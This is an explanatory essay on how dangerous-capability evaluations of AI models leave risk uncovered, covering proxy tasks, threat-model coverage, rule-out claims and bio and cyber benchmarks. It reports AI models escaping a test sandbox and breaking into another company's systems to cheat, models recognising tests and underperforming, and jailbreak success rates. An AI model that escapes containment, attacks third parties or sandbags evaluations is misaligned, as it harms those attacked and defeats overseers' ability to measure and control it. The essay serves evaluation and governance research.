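# Measuring and reporting the risk that AI safety evaluations leave uncovered

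## What a safety evaluation stands in for, and what it leaves out

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can perform, or help someone perform, a necessary step on a route to serious harm. The companies that build the most capable models run these tests before release, mostly on biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that act without human direction, and use the results to help decide how heavily to guard a model. Evaluators cannot test the harm itself, for example by having a volunteer try to start an epidemic with a model's help. They instead replace the real step with a safer or cheaper one, called a proxy task, such as a written exam or an attack on a simulated computer network. How much risk this substitution leaves uncovered, and how developers should estimate and report it, are among the less settled questions in AI governance.

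### From an exam score to an attack

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes Beam, the first open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and alter) from the company Reflection. Reflection tested Beam on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about laboratory methods and troubleshooting that virology experts wrote and reviewed. A response earns credit only if it picks every correct statement and no incorrect one. Beam got 52% of the 107 text-only questions right, and human experts scored 21.1%. Reflection then had to decide what this meant for the chance of a biological attack, and it rated Beam's effect on that risk as "Limited".

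To get from the score to the rating, a developer needs a threat model, which describes who or what could cause a harm, by what route, with what help from an AI model, and how large the harm would be. Reflection considered a novice who wants to recreate a known pandemic virus. The route is called the harm pathway, the sequence of steps that leads from an AI capability to real-world harm. Here the steps would roughly be knowledge, planning, obtaining materials, laboratory work and release. The virology test addresses the knowledge step. Reflection notes that the test does not assess laboratory execution or how much the model improves a user's performance.

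Uplift is the difference between what a person can do with the model and what they can do without it. Measuring it requires an experiment with people. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes one in which participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on a detailed rubric, while those who had Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored 63%, an uplift of 2.53 times. Every participant's plan still contained critical failures. Anthropic had set 2.8 times as the threshold for stronger safeguards.

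That number is a proxy for whether a model has reached a capability threshold, the level at which a developer's safety policy calls for stronger safeguards or other action. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one such threshold at the point where AI systems can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and deploy, chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. The threshold therefore concerns help with an actual weapon, while the 2.8 is a score on a planning exercise.

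Reflection also ran a trial in which twenty people from non-scientific backgrounds had five hours to write a plan, ten using Beam and ten using Kimi K3, a rival open-weight model. No group worked without AI, so the trial could compare the two models but could not measure uplift in the sense above. Seventeen of the twenty participants scored zero. Reflection concluded that neither model offers novices material uplift. The scores are consistent with that conclusion, but they could also be this low because the task was so hard, or the time limit so short, that almost nobody could have scored above zero with any tool.

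Outsiders usually learn of such results from a system card, which documents the testing of one model at release. The newer risk report assesses a developer's models and safeguards together, and Anthropic aims to publish one every three to six months. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that a risk report goes further than a system card because the company has to give an overall assessment of risk and its reasons for proceeding.

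### Where the gaps open

Anthropic's virology results resemble Reflection's. On the version of the test with images, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48.3%, compared with 22.1% for experts. Yet Anthropic finds it hard to tell from strong results how much the model would help someone attempting a months-long project from start to finish. It does not know how skilled the attackers would be, experts disagree about how much hands-on skill matters, and the tests are proxies. Difficulties like these have four sources, which need different solutions.

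One thing an evaluation can leave out is a threat that nobody modelled. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models taking an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, to get information that helped them cheat. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from a Washington think tank, treats the incident as a case of dangerous capability and loss of control compounding each other. The isolation shows that OpenAI had considered escape in a general way, but its test design apparently did not account for models attacking a third party in order to cheat on the test.

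Evaluations can also leave steps in the threat model untested. Coverage is the extent to which a set of evaluations addresses the steps, actors and routes in a threat model, and developers often acknowledge that theirs is partial. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) groups its biology tests under knowledge and experimental design, and acknowledges that they do not cover every capability that could matter in real use. Reflection's trial likewise stopped at the written plan. Because an untested step does not affect the scores, readers can easily assume that it adds no risk.

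Even when evaluators test a step, the test may differ from the real task. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns that accuracy on written or simulated tasks may not predict laboratory performance, and *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) makes the same point about proxy tasks in which people and AI work together. CSIS cites results that fit this warning. Non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol, but a 153-person laboratory trial of mid-2025 models found no significant effect on completing the work.

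Finally, the number may be unreliable. One of Reflection's ten Beam users scored above zero, and the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.3% to about 45%. Among the Kimi K3 users, one person earned roughly 85% of the group's points. Weak elicitation also distorts results. Elicitation is the prompting, tools, training and effort that evaluators use to bring out a model's full ability, and a little more of it can change the result. On a ten-item computer-based biology task, Beam averaged 27.9% per attempt but 51.6% when Reflection counted the best of three attempts at each item; an attacker can also make repeated attempts.

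A trial with two thousand participants instead of twenty would have narrowed Reflection's error bars, but it still would not have tested the laboratory steps. A complete list of threats, in turn, would not reduce the statistical uncertainty in a test with only three participants.

### Four quantities that go by the name of risk

Uncovered risk is the part of the estimated risk that depends on steps, actors or routes that evaluations tested only weakly or not at all. If Reflection's view of Beam depends partly on novices failing in the laboratory, and no Beam user entered one, then that part of the estimate is uncovered. The uncovered risk may be small, since laboratory work is difficult and evidence from outside AI testing supports this. But the support for that part of the estimate comes from general knowledge and judgement, and readers should be able to see that.

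Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards. It includes the risk that evaluations leave uncovered and any well-tested danger that gets past the safeguards, so it can change while coverage stays the same. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* covers an August 2026 disclosure that Anthropic's blocking filters had not run on contractor traffic for eleven months, until April 2026. Residual risk was higher in those months than it would have been with the filters on, but no capability test would have detected the difference. A new laboratory trial, by contrast, shrinks the uncovered part and may raise or lower the risk estimate without changing any safeguard.

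The other distinction is between marginal and absolute risk. Marginal risk is what one developer's models add to the risk from everyone else's, while absolute risk is the level of risk if all developers acted alike. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that ten companies offer equally capable models, which together raise the yearly chance of an attack from 1% to 3%. If one company withdrew its model, the attacker would use another, so each company can truthfully report a marginal risk near zero, and none of their reports would include the increase of two percentage points.

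Beam's "limited" rating is a marginal one, meaning no material change relative to comparable open-weight models. On a test about human pathogens of biosecurity concern, all 13 models that Reflection compared beat the expert reference of 31%, and Beam came first with 61%, one point ahead of several others. By the marginal standard, Beam adds little because other models score almost as high. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) discusses this as a "boiling frog" problem, in which every developer measures itself against a rising baseline and absolute risk can climb without anyone detecting it. The marginal view is still defensible, since a company deciding whether to release its own model controls only its own contribution. Anthropic reports both marginal and absolute risk, and its policy requires explicit approval from its board and its oversight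 trust when a marginal argument plays a major role in a decision to proceed.

A capability threshold doesn't directly measure any of these quantities. Ziosi and colleagues contrast AI with American civil aviation, which sets a limit on risk itself. The probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. AI developers mostly set limits on capability and treat it as a proxy for risk, and a virology exam is in turn a proxy for capability.

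### Why "cannot" is harder to show than "can"

If a model breaks into a test server without cheating or guessing, that one success is enough to show that it can break into that server. If it fails, either it lacks the ability or the evaluator did not bring the ability out, and the evaluator cannot tell which from the failure alone. A rule-out claim, the claim that test results show a model lacks a dangerous capability, therefore also needs evidence about how well the evaluator searched for that capability.

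Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, gave this argument its standard form in two papers in late 2024. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that evaluations can establish lower bounds on a model's ability but not upper bounds. Their best illustration comes from a benchmark on exploiting buffer overflows, a common class of memory flaw in software. GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of them in the original tests. When another team gave the same model better tools and a better procedure, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when allowed several attempts.

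It would be too strong to conclude that failures carry no information. How much they carry depends on the chance that the evaluators would have found the capability had it been there. Call that chance *d*, and let *p* be the probability that the model has the capability, as judged before the test. After a failure the probability is

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)].

Suppose the odds are even that a model has a capability. If a search that would catch it nine times in ten finds nothing, the probability falls to about 9%. If the search would catch it only three times in ten, the probability falls only to about 41%. Both teams would report a score of zero. Barnett and Thiergart observe that no principled method exists for telling whether elicitation is close to its best, so *d*, the chance that the search catches the capability, is a guess.

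Proxy tasks complicate the matter further, because ruling out a danger and showing one require different proxies. A proxy can rule out a danger only if any model that fails it would also fail the dangerous task. To show a danger, passing the proxy must be enough to make the harmful step achievable. A virology exam may work tolerably well for ruling out a danger, but it works badly for showing one. Because Beam scored 52%, Reflection cannot rule out the danger on the grounds that Beam lacks virology knowledge, and has to argue from some other step in the pathway or from what rival models already offer. The score does not show that Beam could guide anyone through the laboratory work.

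Opus 4 scored below the 2.8 mark in its trial, but Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards because it was no longer comfortable ruling out the need for them. That standard requires less evidence than showing that the safeguards were needed.

### The assumptions of 2024, and what has strained them

Rule-out claims rest on assumptions that developers seldom wrote down. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) sets out to list them. Three concern existing models: that evaluators have thought of every relevant threat, that a model that fails the proxy task would also fail the dangerous one, and that elicitation has been adequate for the threat in question, which for misuse means at least as good as an attacker's. Barnett and Thiergart thought all three might be defensible for misuse by people, if evaluators had advantages such as versions of the model without safety training. They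 saw no clear way to justify them for AI systems acting on their own, which might use routes that no human would notice.

Seven more assumptions concern future models. Developers planned to watch for harmless forerunners of dangerous abilities and to stop in time. That plan requires the same three assumptions, applied to future threats and to the forerunners. It also requires that the dangerous ability depends on the forerunner, that enough additional training separates the two for a test to fall in between, that evaluators track everything that drives capability, and that their forecasts are accurate.

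Two years on, elicitation looks like the weakest point. In the October 2024 entry of its public log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as taking the best of several answers, though it judged the risk of substantial under-elicitation low. That lapse can be fixed, but a model that behaves differently under test is a harder problem. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that a dip in the measured uplift from Claude Opus 4.6 could mean that the model helps less or that it recognised the trial and underperformed. Evaluators also have less of an advantage with open-weight models, since attackers can retrain the model just as its makers can.

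The Hugging Face break-in counts against the assumption that threat modelling is complete. It involved autonomous action, the area where the two authors had the least confidence. The assumption about proxies supports a conclusion only when a model fails the test. Models now pass the written biology tests, so the assumption no longer supports a conclusion from them.

Anthropic admitted in the same October 2024 entry that its forecasting techniques could not give confident predictions of the margin between one round of tests and a dangerous level. In February 2026 it wrote that confidently ruling out its threshold for automated AI research was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like, though it still ruled it out for Opus 4.6. That month's risk report made a related argument, that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. METR (2026),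 an independent evaluator, reviewed the argument and did not find the conclusion adequately supported.

Barnett and Thiergart proposed that regulators make developers publish their assumptions, have outside experts review them, and halt development where the justification is inadequate. Anthropic's current policy partly matches this proposal. At each capability threshold, it recommends that developers across the industry make "a strong argument" for safety, because Anthropic cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations would settle whether a model is safe. Anthropic also says it cannot commit to following those recommendations unilaterally.

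## Breaking the threat model into steps and matching tests to them

To find out which parts of a threat model the tests cover, an assessor first has to describe it in enough detail to match tests to its parts. The assessor starts by listing the actors who might cause harm, the targets they might choose and the routes they might take, then discards the least important combinations. Each remaining combination becomes a scenario, which the assessor splits into steps. Finally, the assessor assigns every test to the step it bears on and marks each step as tested directly, tested by proxy or untested.

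SaferAI, a research organisation that works on AI risk management, has published a detailed version of this procedure for cyberattacks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the general method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it. The larger aim is to estimate the yearly harm in dollars, using probabilities from expert elicitation (a structured procedure for getting estimates from specialists). The early stages are useful even to an assessor who never computes that estimate.

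### From 560 combinations to nine

SaferAI classified actors using a five-level scale from the American research institute RAND. The scale runs from hobbyists to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. SaferAI drew its targets from government lists of critical infrastructure, which gave it sixteen sectors, such as healthcare and energy. It started with seven types of attack as routes, including phishing and denial of service. Together these make 560 combinations, far too many to model in detail.

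To shorten the list, Murray and colleagues kept combinations that attackers have often used and dropped implausible ones, such as hobbyists attacking well-guarded defence targets. They also favoured scenarios in which AI might make attackers more skilled, let them do more at once, or make a previously impossible attack possible. When they applied the method, they removed near-duplicates and sorted the sectors into four broad groups.

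Nine scenarios remained, including phishing by hobbyists, ransomware attacks by a criminal gang, sabotage of infrastructure, and espionage by a state. Ransomware and sabotage each appear twice, once against a small target and once against a large one, to show whether AI lets the same attacker take on better-defended victims.

Pruning in favor of common attacks tends to remove the ones that only AI makes practical, because historical records mostly describe attacks that people made without AI. Murray and colleagues partly correct for this by deliberately adding a few novel elements. Their cyber study also includes only scenarios in which they expect AI to give non-negligible uplift. This choice is harder to defend, because an evaluation is meant to find out whether AI gives uplift.

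All nine scenarios also begin with a human attacker. No human attacker directed the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face, so that incident fits none of the nine. This is a limit of scope rather than an error, since the study is about misuse, but a developer that copied the list unchanged would miss such incidents. The developer would also inherit the study's unit of harm. Murray and colleagues measure all harm in dollars for consistency, while acknowledging that attacks on infrastructure can kill people.

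Every assessor has to discard some combinations. A simple precaution is to list them in an appendix, with a reason for each. These combinations are untested, so their risk still belongs in the total, even if the assessor can only put rough bounds on it.

The reasons should also be specific to an actor. CSIS pictures each actor on a partly built ladder below a gate, the point at which a given harm becomes feasible. The actor's money, staff, materials and expertise are the existing rungs, and AI may add some of the missing ones. The same model can leave a novice far from being able to cause the harm while giving a well-equipped laboratory the last capability it lacked. An assessor who drops a scenario because novices could not carry it out has therefore not ruled it out for the laboratory.

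### How finely to split

SaferAI first divides each scenario into four quantities: the number of actors, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. It then mainly subdivides the chance of success. Murray and colleagues did this using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 tactics, from reconnaissance to the final damage.

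A tactic becomes a step only if failing at it would make the whole attack fail. The modellers also try not to count the same obstacle twice. For instance, a company's poor handling of backups makes it easier for an attacker to spread through the network and to do lasting damage at the end. They counted it in the step for spreading and mostly left it out of the step for damage.

Choosing how finely to divide a threat model involves a trade-off. Small steps are easier to estimate because an expert does not have to combine several considerations into one number. They also match benchmarks better, since most benchmarks test narrow skills, and they show which part of the attack contributes most to the risk.

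But an expert who estimates a broad step, such as whether a state will get into a network, can draw on knowledge of how often states get in by any means. Once the modeller breaks that step into named methods, the estimate leaves out any method missing from the list. Experts may also picture different mechanisms for neighbouring small steps, so the combined result may describe an attack that could not happen. Smaller steps also mean more work for the experts. The scenario of ransomware against a small company has ten quantities to estimate at five levels of AI capability, so each expert makes 50 estimates in each of two rounds.

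Murray and colleagues stop splitting a threat model into smaller steps when an expert could reasonably estimate each step and the steps separate the different ways AI might help. They leave a step whole when good data exist on how often it succeeds but not on how it is carried out. For state attackers, whose methods are often secret, this means using broad steps.

How finely a developer divides the threat model into steps also affects how complete the testing looks. If the developer has tested its AI model only on exploiting software flaws, "getting in" looks tested when it is a single step. When it is split into exploiting software flaws and deceiving an employee, the second step is clearly untested.

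### Steps in a row and routes side by side

If every step has to succeed, the chance that the whole attack succeeds is

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where each p is the chance of completing a step for an attacker who has completed the ones before it. In SaferAI's scenario of ransomware against a small company, nine steps have an uncertain outcome, from getting in to encrypting the files. Without AI, Murray and colleagues put the chance of getting through all nine at 6.4%. That looks like a difficult attack, yet nine steps that each succeed about 74% of the time would be enough to produce it.

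Because the terms multiply, help with a step raises P by the same factor as it raises that step's term. Raising a step from 90% to 100% increases P by about a ninth, while raising one from 20% to 60% triples it. Assessors therefore look for a bottleneck, a step that stops most would-be attackers, because help with it changes the risk most.

Attackers may also have alternatives. If any one of several routes is enough and the attacker can try them all, the chance that at least one works is

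1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

If an attacker can try two independent routes that work 30% and 20% of the time, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 44%. Murray and colleagues treat separately an attacker who must commit to one route, whose chance of success is at most that of the best route, here 30%.

The formula for alternatives assumes that the routes succeed or fail independently, but often they won't. A company that is careless about updating its software is probably careless about phishing too. In the extreme case, if two routes each have a 50% chance and always succeed or fail together, the overall chance is 50%, but the formula gives 75%. For steps in a series, ignoring this kind of connection makes the estimate too low. Two 50% steps that always succeed or fail together have a joint chance of 50%, but an assessor who multiplied them would get 25%. Defining each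 p as conditional on the earlier steps avoids this error, provided that the experts do condition on them.

AI also connects the steps of an intrusion, because a model that is good at one step is likely to be good at others. SaferAI partly accounts for this by tying the estimates to benchmark scores, so a stronger model can raise the estimates for several steps at once.

When the steps form a series, convincing evidence that attackers still fail at one necessary step limits the whole product, regardless of the untested steps. One good test may therefore be enough to support a rule-out claim. When the steps are alternatives, the same evidence limits only one route, and the attacker can take an untested one, so a rule-out claim needs a good test of every route.

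### Where to aim the tests

Few developers have the resources to test every step thoroughly for every model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an industry group's report on its members' practices, describes three types of assessment that differ in the resources they require and in what they can establish.

A relative capability assessment, which compares a new model with one the developer has already evaluated, takes the least work. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than a model the developer judged safe to release, the developer infers that the new one is safe too. The comparison tests no additional steps in the threat model, so anything the developer failed to test the first time remains untested. It can also mislead when a model gains a new kind of ability, such as operating a computer, while its general scores stay low. It is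 even less reliable near a capability threshold, because a small gain on a benchmark may reflect a large change in what the model can help with.

In a bottleneck assessment, evaluators test one ability that experts consider necessary for the harm. If the model lacks it, the bottleneck would remain even if everyone had the model. This conclusion depends on whether the experts picked the right step. The Frontier Model Forum's example is devising a new biological threat, which experts agree is a bottleneck. A model that cannot do this might still help an attacker in other ways. Evaluators also usually test one model at a time, so they miss attackers who combine two models with complementary strengths.

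A threat simulation assessment covers a longer stretch of the scenario. Some novices might work through a safe version of several consecutive steps with the model while others do so without it, or a model might attack a test network on its own. Evaluators don't have to guess in advance which step is the bottleneck, and the result reflects the difficulty of getting from one step to the next.

Even so, the organisers have to use proxies for legal and safety reasons. They also give participants things that real attackers would struggle to get, such as a clear goal, a laboratory and materials, so the success rates may be too high. A small trial, on the other hand, can miss a real effect. Because these studies are so expensive, the Frontier Model Forum suggests that they may work best as periodic checks on AI models in general, not as a test of each release.

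The natural order is to start with the comparison, which takes little effort, move to bottlenecks if the comparison is inconclusive, and turn to simulation when no bottleneck clearly remains. In practice, developers often run all three in parallel.

A bottleneck assessment requires identifying the bottlenecks first, and Google DeepMind has tried to do this systematically for cyberattacks. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa et al., 2025) analysed more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with other incident data, and identified seven types of attack, which SaferAI later used as its starting point. Ten offensive security experts at Google then estimated the cost of repeating thirteen high-impact attacks, including Stuxnet and the WannaCry ransomware outbreak.

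For each phase of an attack, the experts estimated how many days of work and how much money a Google specialist of median skill would need without AI. Any phase that took at least 10% of the total counted as a bottleneck.

| Phase | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck (of 13) | Average share of resources |
|---|---|---|
| Building the attack tools ("weaponization") | 9 | 35.9% |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.2% |
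| Carrying out the final aim | 5 | 17.6% |
| Exploiting a weakness | 4 | 9.8% |
| Delivering the attack to the target | 4 | 8.3% |
| Controlling the compromised machines | 3 | 6.4% |
| Installing a lasting foothold | 2 | 3.2% |

Rodriguez and colleagues observe that AI evaluations focus heavily on exploiting vulnerabilities and often overlook reconnaissance, avoiding detection and keeping access. The table supports their point about reconnaissance. Its low figure for exploitation may be partly due to labelling, since building the attack tools can include writing the code that exploits a weakness. The table is evidence against their point about keeping access, because installing a foothold was seldom a bottleneck. The reason to test that step is evidence that AI may be good at it.

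Cost is also an imperfect guide to what stops attackers. An afternoon's work that usually fails can stop more of them than weeks of routine work that nearly always succeeds. Murray and colleagues also emphasize likelihood more than cost, but their reason is that likelihood might apply to more kinds of risk. The sample is biased too. The thirteen cases are famous because the attackers got somewhere, so a step that stops most novices at the outset wouldn't show up in them. The estimates are best read as a guide to where AI could reduce a skilled attacker's effort.

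### Matching tests to steps

Murray and colleagues looked at two dozen cyber benchmarks and kept two. They rejected most of the others for using multiple-choice questions, which are unrealistic, or for relying on another AI model to mark the answers. Cybench, one of the two they kept, is a set of 40 puzzles in the style of hacking competitions. The other, BountyBench, asks a model to find, exploit or repair 40 real software flaws taken from schemes that pay people for reporting them.

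For a ransomware attack on a small company, they published the benchmark they chose for each step and their reason for choosing it. They chose BountyBench for the step of getting in because its tasks include attacking applications exposed to the internet. They found no ideal benchmark for spreading from one machine to another, so they used Cybench because a few of its tasks involve several servers. They also used Cybench for the ransom negotiation, reasoning that its cryptography puzzles give some indication of how well a model could encrypt the victim's files, which may affect the negotiation. To save effort, they didn't seek new estimates for steps that attackers already complete at least 85% of the time, such as collecting files, because AI could improve those success rates only a little.

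Matching tests to steps this loosely can make an untested step look tested. The problem is clearest in the hobbyist phishing scenario. Its central step is deceiving people, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they had no benchmark for this. Their risk estimate for the scenario still varies with the hacking scores, because they assume that skill at hacking indicates something about skill at deception.

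The assessor marks a step as untested if no score on the assigned test could change the estimate for that step. Otherwise, the assessor marks it as tested directly if the actor in the threat model carried out the actual step against a realistic target, and as tested by proxy if the evaluators replaced the actor, the step or the target with something safer or cheaper.

The next table applies these marks to an invented ransomware attack and an invented set of tests. It has separate columns for a criminal gang using the model and for the model acting alone, since a test may suit one case but not the other.

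| Step | Test | Gang using the model | Model alone | Gang's chance of success without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get in by exploiting an exposed application | Model attacks copies of real applications | Proxy | Direct | 30% |
| Get in by deceiving an employee | None | Untested | Untested | 20% |
| Gain administrator rights | Hacking puzzles | Proxy | Proxy | 50% |
| Spread through the network | Simulated network with no defenders | Proxy | Proxy | 60% |
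| Steal and encrypt files | Cryptography puzzles | Proxy | Proxy | 80% |
| Extract a ransom | None | Untested | Untested | 30% |

Of the twelve cells, one has a direct test, seven have a proxy and four have neither. The test of exposed applications counts as direct only for the model acting alone, because no person took part in it. A gang using the model might achieve less than the model did in the test, or considerably more.

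The gang needs only one of the two ways in to work, so without AI it gets in 44% of the time. It gets as far as encrypting the victim's files 0.44 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 10.6% of the time. This product excludes the ransom payment because the victim has to restore its systems whether or not it pays.

Suppose the developer runs every test on the list and finds that the model gives no help. The risk could still be higher than 10.6%, because none of the tests covers phishing. If the model's phishing messages raise the gang's success with employees from 20% to 60%, the gang gets in 72% of the time, and the figure for the whole attack rises to 17.3%. The test scores would be the same, so readers would need the table, where the phishing row is blank, to see that this risk was not tested.

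### Why a count of questions is not coverage

One shortcut is to count how many test questions concern each risk. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) did this in *Bench-2-CoP* for the four systemic risks in the code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act. They used a language model to label 194,955 questions from six public benchmarks with the capabilities and tendencies that the code lists, then grouped the labels under the four risks.

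| Risk | Share of all questions | Largest component | Questions on the most relevant capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 88.2% | Tendency to state falsehoods: 104,640 | Manipulating, persuading or deceiving: 642 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) | 1.7% | Tendency to use capabilities harmfully: 1,857 | CBRN knowledge and reasoning: 17 |
| Cyber offence | 0.8% | Lawlessness: 1,353 | Offensive cyber skills: 31 |
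| Loss of control | 0.4% | Misalignment with human intent: 813 | Evading human oversight: 0 |

These percentages are shares of questions, so the 88.2% does not show that the benchmarks cover most of the danger from manipulation. Nearly all of those questions concern false statements or social bias, and many are ordinary exam questions on which a wrong answer counts as a false statement. Only 642, or about 0.3% of the whole collection, concern manipulation, persuasion or deception directly.

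The categories also overlap. The same 1,353 questions on lawlessness count towards both cyber offence and CBRN risks, and the 813 on misalignment count towards both manipulation and loss of control. Most of those 813 test knowledge of ethical theories. A category's share also depends on how many questions the other categories contain. Adding a million questions about social bias would sharply reduce the share for cyber offence, even though the cyber tests would be just as good. A coverage table avoids this problem because each step gets one row, however many questions test it.

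The small numbers could be wrong because of labelling errors. Prandi and colleagues checked the labelling model against human experts on 597 questions and found substantial agreement. But if only 17 questions in nearly 195,000 concern CBRN capabilities, a proportional sample of 597 would contain about 0.05 of them on average, so the check provides almost no evidence of how well the model identified the rare categories. Prandi and colleagues argue that gaps this large would remain even with a fair amount of labelling error, which is plausible for benchmarks that consist mostly of exam questions.

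The count omits the specialised evaluations that companies run or commission, often in private, so it cannot show that developers leave these risks untested. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge this. The count does support their narrower conclusion that widely used public benchmarks cannot by themselves give regulators the evidence that the code requires.

### Promising that no serious threat is missing

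A coverage table shows gaps only for threats that someone thought to include. Anthropic once promised to address the omitted threats too. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, required the company to map the most likely and most consequential threat models and make a "compelling case" that it had not left any threat model with substantial risk unevaluated. This was demanding because the company had to show that something was absent, as with a rule-out claim, so the value of its case depended on how hard it had searched.

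*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) rated that version and eleven other companies' policies on a scale from 0%, where a policy does not mention a practice, to 100%, where it meets the highest standard. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, but got only 26% for risk identification, which includes finding and modelling threats. On risk modelling alone, Meta scored 41% and xAI 31%, and no other company scored above 29%. Meta did best because it publishes concrete threat scenarios and commits to mapping the causes that could lead to each catastrophe.

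All twelve companies scored 10% or less on having a process for finding kinds of risk that are not yet on anyone's list. This is the most telling result for Anthropic's promise, because without such a process it is hard to see what a compelling case would have consisted of.

SaferAI produces the ratings and gives higher scores for the sort of risk modelling it develops. The ratings also measure only what a company's policy commits it to. Anthropic may have searched more widely than its policy required, but an outsider had no way of knowing whether it did.

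Version 3, released in February 2026 after SaferAI had finished its assessment, relies on broader arguments. Its closest equivalent to the old promise is the "strong argument" for safety, which Anthropic recommends but does not commit to making. Version 3 also introduced the risk reports.

The overall assessment in a risk report can cover threats that no test addressed, unlike a list of test scores. But a missing threat model is easier to overlook in an overall assessment than when the company has promised to account for every substantial threat model. Readers can check for omissions only if the report lists the threat models the company considered, gives the tests for each, and explains why the company excluded others.

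## Judging how closely a test resembles the real step

Most of the tested cells in a coverage table are marked "proxy", which can mean a near copy of the real step or a multiple-choice exam. An assessor therefore has to compare each proxy with the step it replaces and decide whether the differences make the risk look larger or smaller than it is. Eight comparisons reveal most of the important differences.

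| What to compare | Common mismatch | Effect on the risk estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Skill of the actor | Participants know more than the actor in the threat model | Overstates the actor's chance of success, but may understate uplift, since experts need less help |
| Length of the task | The test takes hours and the real step takes months | Overstates what a model can do alone; understates what a person could do with more time |
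| Hands-on knowledge | Written answers replace physical work | Overstates |
| Tools and budget | Evaluators spend less, or build worse tools, than an attacker would | Understates |
| | Evaluators supply equipment that an attacker would have to obtain | Overstates |
| Active defenders | Nobody is watching for the attack | Overstates |
| Safeguards | Off in the test, on in the public version | Overstates the risk from the public version |
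| | On in the test, though an attacker could get around them | Understates |
| Person plus AI, or AI alone | The model works alone, though an attacker would steer it | Understates |
| | The model answers questions alone, though a person would have to act on the answers | Overstates |
| Recognising the test | The model identifies the test and underperforms | Understates |

Whether a test is easier or harder than the real step determines which results are informative. A network without defenders is easier to break into than a real one, so a model that fails there would probably fail against a defended network too, but a success is weaker evidence that it could break into one. If the evaluators withhold tools that an attacker would have, a success is convincing, but a model that fails might have succeeded with those tools. Counting the mismatches in each direction won't give an overall answer,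 since a test could match the real step in seven respects and still be a poor guide because it leaves out the laboratory work.

The row on safeguards depends on what the assessor wants to learn. To find out what a model can do, evaluators should switch the safeguards off. To estimate residual risk, they need to know how often the safeguards hold, and a single refusal rate tends to make them look more reliable than they are. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that its Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own set of attempts to trick it into forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made eight attempts would succeed at least once about half the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers high-risk, so the true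 figure could be well above or below that.

Defenders make more difference at some targets than at others. In an exercise that the American cybersecurity agency CISA described in August 2026, its human testers got into two organisations. Starks (2026), in *Water sector passes, government sector fails*, reports that one, a water facility, quickly detected and blocked the intrusion, while the other, a government organisation, failed to act on its security alerts. A test without defenders would have badly overstated the risk at the water facility but barely overstated it at the government organisation.

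### Biology: exams in place of laboratories

Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, reviewed what eight AI companies had published about their biological testing by June 2025. The review was for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Ho and Berg found no published biological evaluations from four of the companies (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek). Among the others, automatically marked question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

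Companies most often used three public question sets, which differ a good deal in how closely they resemble real work. Ho and Berg consider the Virology Capabilities Test the most informative, because its questions cover practical troubleshooting that is hard to look up. In one part of LAB-Bench, a broader set of biology questions, models must find errors that the question-writers inserted into published protocols, but an attacker could look up the correct version. The third set, WMDP, is more like a science quiz.

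The less public evaluations were harder to judge. In its planning trial with Claude Opus 4, Anthropic defined "significant additional risk" as five times the internet-only group's score. That group scored 25%, so the threshold, taken literally, would be 125%. Ho and Berg could not tell whether scores above 100% were possible, because the system card did not give the range. Companies also rarely run each other's private tests, so no one could say how a rival's model would have done.

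Sceptics most often object that laboratory work depends on physical skill that people acquire only by practice, and that attackers need equipment that is expensive and hard to obtain unnoticed. Ho and Berg found that the evaluations barely addressed either objection. They think both have some force but may be overstated, since virologists do not rank physical skill far above other obstacles and many people already have access to laboratories. They concluded that the tests gave no strong evidence that AI could enable an amateur to build a weapon, but that Anthropic was still largely justified in applying stronger safeguards because the tests could not rule out that possibility.

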